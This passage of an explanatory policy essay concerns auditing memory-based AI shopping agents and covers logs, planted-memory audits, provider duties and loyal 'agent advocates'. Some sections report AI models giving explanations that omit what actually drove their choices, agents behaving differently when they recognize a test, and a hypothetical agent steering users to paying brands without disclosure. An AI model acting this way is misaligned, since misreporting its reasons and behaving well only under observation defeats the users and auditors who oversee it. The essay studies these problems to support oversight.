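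### How a memory log would work

A general explanation of the kind Article 27 of the DSA requires from platforms, such as "We consider your preferences and past orders", might be accurate, but it wouldn't help Nora find out why there are nappies in her basket. A log of the memories the agent used for each action could help her find the reason.

Since the agent's software already adds the relevant memories to each request, ordinary code can copy them into a log, along with their origin. It can also record what the agent searched for, which products the shop returned and which ones went into the basket. The model doesn't have to explain anything. Nora's log for this week's order might begin like this:

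| Memory the model received | Origin |
|---|---|
| Has type 2 diabetes | Nora mentioned it in a chat about breakfast |
| Wants to spend at most €90 a week | Nora's instruction |
| Has an infant at home | The software inferred it from a receipt for baby formula |

The third row would probably be enough for Nora to spot the mistake. But the log shows what the model received, not what changed the order. To test that, the software could plan the same basket ten times with the entry about the infant and ten times without it. If nappies appeared in nine of the baskets planned with the entry and none of those planned without it, the entry would almost certainly be the cause. One run of each would prove little, because a model can fill the basket differently each time it gets the same request.

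Even this test can miss a cause when two memories overlap. Suppose one entry records Nora's diabetes and another that she avoids sugary desserts. Removing only one might leave the basket unchanged, which would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. The software would have to remove both together to detect their effect. Twenty runs for every order would also be expensive, so a company might do them only when a user disputes a purchase.

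Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents they studied already showed detailed records of their actions, and another six showed summaries of their reasoning. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues propose a standard record called a "Minimal Explanation Packet" and include memory among the things people should be able to inspect. With a common format, a consumer group could compare logs from several companies.

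A log would not cover information the model learned in training, because the agent doesn't retrieve it through a search. The log could also become another store of sensitive data, with Nora's diagnosis copied into it every week. The software could save a link to each memory instead of its text, so that deleting the memory would also remove it from the log. But then Nora might delete the entry about the infant and lose her evidence for a refund. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full text only until she can no longer return the goods.

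### Why not just ask the agent?

Nora could ask her agent why it ordered nappies, but the answer might be wrong. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the order.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments on this problem. In one early test, researchers put the correct answer in the same position in every example in a prompt. Models then tended to pick that position for a new question, but gave other reasons for their choice. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers put a hint about the answer into the question. Models trained to reason step by step mentioned relying on such hints less than 20% of the time.

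These reasoning models still gave more accurate accounts than models without that training. The experiments also used exam-style questions and models that companies have since replaced, so the 20% figure is not an estimate for current shopping agents. But the experiments show that an explanation can sound sensible and leave out the deciding factor. Nora's agent might write that it picked a yoghurt because it is low in sugar. The yoghurt could indeed be low in sugar, even if the agent chose it because of a note that she likes premium brands.

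Researchers are trying to check explanations against what happens inside the model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that puts the internal computation behind each step of written reasoning into words, then trains a classifier to detect where the reasoning stops being faithful. The method works on different datasets and kinds of model, but it needs access to the model's internals, which ordinary users of commercial agents don't have. For now, Nora should rely on the log and treat the agent's explanation as a guess.

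### An audit with planted memories

A log helps Nora check her own order, but she couldn't use it to find out whether people with a certain memory stored in their accounts generally get worse deals, because she can't see anyone else's basket. An auditor could find this out by creating accounts that differ in a single memory and comparing the deals they get.

The auditor should plant a memory that gives the agent no good reason to choose worse products, such as "Rarely compares prices", because someone who doesn't compare prices still doesn't want to overpay. "Recently got a pay rise" would be a poor choice, because someone with more money might want better coffee.

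1. The auditor creates 120 accounts with the same age, postcode, subscription and shop membership, and gives them the same few weeks of ordinary chats.
2. She randomly divides them into three groups of 40. Accounts in one group mention in a chat that they rarely compare prices. Those in the other two mention that they rarely watch television.
3. She opens each account's memory settings to check that the agent saved the remark.
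4. All the accounts ask for the same ten groceries, without naming brands. One account from each group does so at the same moment, because prices and stock change during the day.
5. She stops before payment and records each product, its price and anything the agent disclosed about payments from brands. At the same time, she looks up the products in a browser that is not logged in.

The two television groups should get similar results. The difference between them shows how much baskets vary by chance, a check that also helped Breuer and colleagues avoid a false conclusion about advertisements. Suppose the audit produces these invented averages:

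| | Rarely compares prices | Rarely watches television, group A | Rarely watches television, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the basket | €48.20 | €42.10 | €41.60 |
| Same products without logging in | €48.20 | €42.10 | €41.60 |
| Products from brands that pay the company | 4.1 of 10 | 2.2 of 10 | 2.3 of 10 |
| Baskets in which the agent disclosed a payment | 3 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

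People who rarely compare prices paid about €6 more than the others, while the two television groups differed by only 50 cents. If a permutation test produced a gap of €6 in just two of 10,000 shuffles, chance would be a poor explanation. Because the auditor assigned the memories at random, she could conclude that the remark about prices made the baskets more expensive.

Unequal pricing can't explain the second row, because the shop charged everyone the same price for the same product. The agent chose different products instead, so a ban on unequal prices, such as Article 21 of China's Provisions, might not apply.

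The results wouldn't show why it did so. The company might promote paying brands to people who are unlikely to notice. Or the model might assume that someone who doesn't compare prices prefers famous brands, which happen to be the ones that pay. To find out, an auditor with access to the company's systems could repeat the test with the payment information removed. If the gap disappeared, the payments would be the likely cause.

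The audit would also not show whether the more expensive products were better, or whether the agent behaves the same way in another shop or with a different memory. Finding no gap would not have cleared the company, because a test with 40 accounts per group could miss a difference of 50 cents.

The last row shows a problem for all three groups. The average basket contained at least two products from paying brands, but the agent disclosed a payment in only eight of the 120 baskets. EU consumer law requires traders to disclose paid placement in search results, though it is unclear whether a basket an agent fills counts as a search result.

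The auditor could then delete the remark about prices from the first group's accounts and repeat the task. If those baskets still cost €6 more, the agent would probably still be using the information in some form.

### Private conversations and agents that recognize tests

Test accounts let auditors avoid reading anyone's chats, but they contain only a few weeks of scripted remarks, while a real user's agent may have years of memories. An auditor inside the company could plant the remark in copies of real memory stores and keep only the average results. This test would be more realistic, but it would use very private data about users and about people like Nora's sister, who never agreed to that use.

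Volunteers might be a better source of data for the auditor. Nora's agent could plan the same basket with and without one of her memories, and she would send the auditor only the difference in price. Her other memories would stay the same, so they could not explain a consistent difference over many runs. The company would have to let users hide a single memory temporarily, and volunteers may not be typical users.

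**An agent may also behave better because it is being tested.** Platforms can recognize an auditor's accounts, and an agent's model can also pick up signs of a test from the conversation. Some recent models have written in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. A new account with little history and an unusually tidy shopping list could well prompt such a remark. Even without one, the model may have been influenced by signs of a test, since models often leave out what influenced them.

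The auditor could vary the wording of the lists and mix the test with ordinary errands. She could also disclose half of her accounts to the company and keep the rest secret. If only the secret accounts got expensive baskets, the company or its software was probably treating the disclosed ones better. Volunteers' accounts also help because they look real.

Outside testing of agents is still rare. Staufer and colleagues found it documented for only three of the 30 agents they examined. Chinese authorities plan standards for auditing agents, but SESEC reports that it is unclear whether these will be mandatory.

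### Which harms should a provider assess?

An auditor who visits once a year will miss a lot, so the company should also have to look for harm itself. The DSA's risk duties concern large-scale harm, which an agent can cause through many small losses. If steering cost ten million people €2 a week each, they would lose more than €1 billion a year in total, but few would bother to complain.

The company has data that could reveal such harms:

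| Possible harm | What the company could measure |
|---|---|
| Steering towards paying partners | How baskets change when the agent has no information about payments |
| Unequal prices | What users with different memories pay for the same product |
| Purchases based on wrong inferences | How often users reject or return a product, and which memory led to it |
| Dependence | How many people try to stop using the agent or change to another, and how many succeed |

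Dependence is the hardest to measure. Time spent is a poor guide, since Nora may use her agent every day because it saves her work. It would be more worrying if she wanted to leave but stayed because no other agent knew her diet, or if an agent with a warm personality made her feel guilty about leaving.

China's guidelines on agents from May 2026 already mention some of these harms. The authorities call for policies against "algorithmic exploitation" and against addiction and emotional dependence among minors and the elderly, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. But they want filing and testing mainly for sensitive sectors. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, they rely largely on companies' self-assessments. A grocery agent would probably fall into the lower-risk group.

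In November, 20 Chinese organizations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a voluntary convention on agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Its eight measures include protecting users and speeding up the use of agents in industry.

A binding duty would work better if regulators said in advance how much harm is too much, which the Commission has not done for TikTok's feed. They might rule that payments from brands may not raise the average basket price by more than 1%. Companies could argue about the limit before they built the product, and an auditor could check afterwards whether they had met it.

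### Agents that serve only the user

Risk duties let a company profit from both sides of a purchase and are meant to limit the resulting harm. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) want to remove the conflict of interest. They distinguish "platform agents", which a platform company controls and designs for its own benefit, from "agent advocates", which act only for their users, much as a lawyer represents a client.

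They expect platform agents to be the default because large companies already have the users and data, and need to earn back what they spent on AI. Such an agent could favour the company's products or its advertisers'. It could also influence people more precisely than a recommender can, because it would have intimate knowledge of each user. The longer people used it, the more they would lose by leaving.

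An advocate could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, where she could control what data it collects. To make this possible, Kapoor and colleagues propose public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. They also want common technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting advocates out. Each agent could carry a credential, which might certify that it owes its user a duty of loyalty.

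Kapoor and colleagues consider several objections. One is that agents might prove too unreliable for wide use, but this has become less convincing now that companies sell agents that fill baskets and send emails. Another is that people may prefer a platform's agent because it is more convenient. Kapoor and colleagues reply that even some risk from platform agents is a good reason to promote alternatives. They also concede that advocates would not prevent fraud or stop agents from colluding.

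Kapoor and colleagues' answer to the problem of incentives is less satisfying. A small company could start with a loyal agent and begin selling places in the basket once it had enough users. They acknowledge this but say that their proposed measures would help and that user-focused companies can build advocates without a platform's permission. But being free to build a loyal agent doesn't ensure that the company will keep it loyal. The credential would be more convincing if a company had to pass regular planted-memory audits to keep it.

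Loyalty can also be hard to define. If the cheapest bread raises Nora's blood sugar and the best one would take her over €90, a duty to serve her does not settle which the agent should buy. But it would rule out choosing a bread because the baker had paid.

Shops may resist agents they do not control. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action over Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, because it did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that its assistants work just like a human assistant. Amazon has a point, since a shop can't easily stop a malfunctioning agent that looks like an ordinary customer. But a shop that can recognize agents can also block a rival's or show it worse offers. Chan and colleagues suggest that services should let in agents without identifiers but could limit how much they can do, which would still protect the shop.

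### Small companies and agents at home

The DSA's threshold of 45 million users makes sense for effects on elections or public debate, which depend heavily on a platform's reach. The harm an agent can do to Nora depends more on whether it can spend her money and read her email, so an agent with only 50,000 users could still empty her bank account.

Full audits would be expensive for small companies, though, and might drive out the independent developers that Kapoor and colleagues hope will build advocates. Regulators could require any company whose agent can spend money to keep a memory log, ask users before paying and disclose payments from brands. Only larger companies would need yearly audits and risk reports. Regulators should also count users of the underlying model, since a fault in it could affect a hundred products that are each too small to need an audit.

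The Index shows how a focus on prominence can leave gaps. It covers only general-purpose agents that attract a lot of public interest or come from a major developer. A specialized grocery agent like Nora's would be left out, however many people used it.

If Nora ran an open model and stored all her memories on her own computer, most of these duties would apply to nobody. No company would hold her data or know which version she was using, and she could have changed the software herself. She would also need less protection, because she could read the complete log and no advertiser could pay to influence her basket unless the software's publisher had built that in. The publisher might still have to document the software and disclose such payments. The shop's duties, including any on prices, would stay the same.

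Kapoor and colleagues expected in 2025 that running a capable agent entirely on a personal device would be impractical for some time. Many "local" agents may therefore store memories on the user's device but send the relevant ones to a company's model with each request. Nora's agent would then send her diagnosis to the company every time she planned a dinner, and that company should have the same duties as any other provider.
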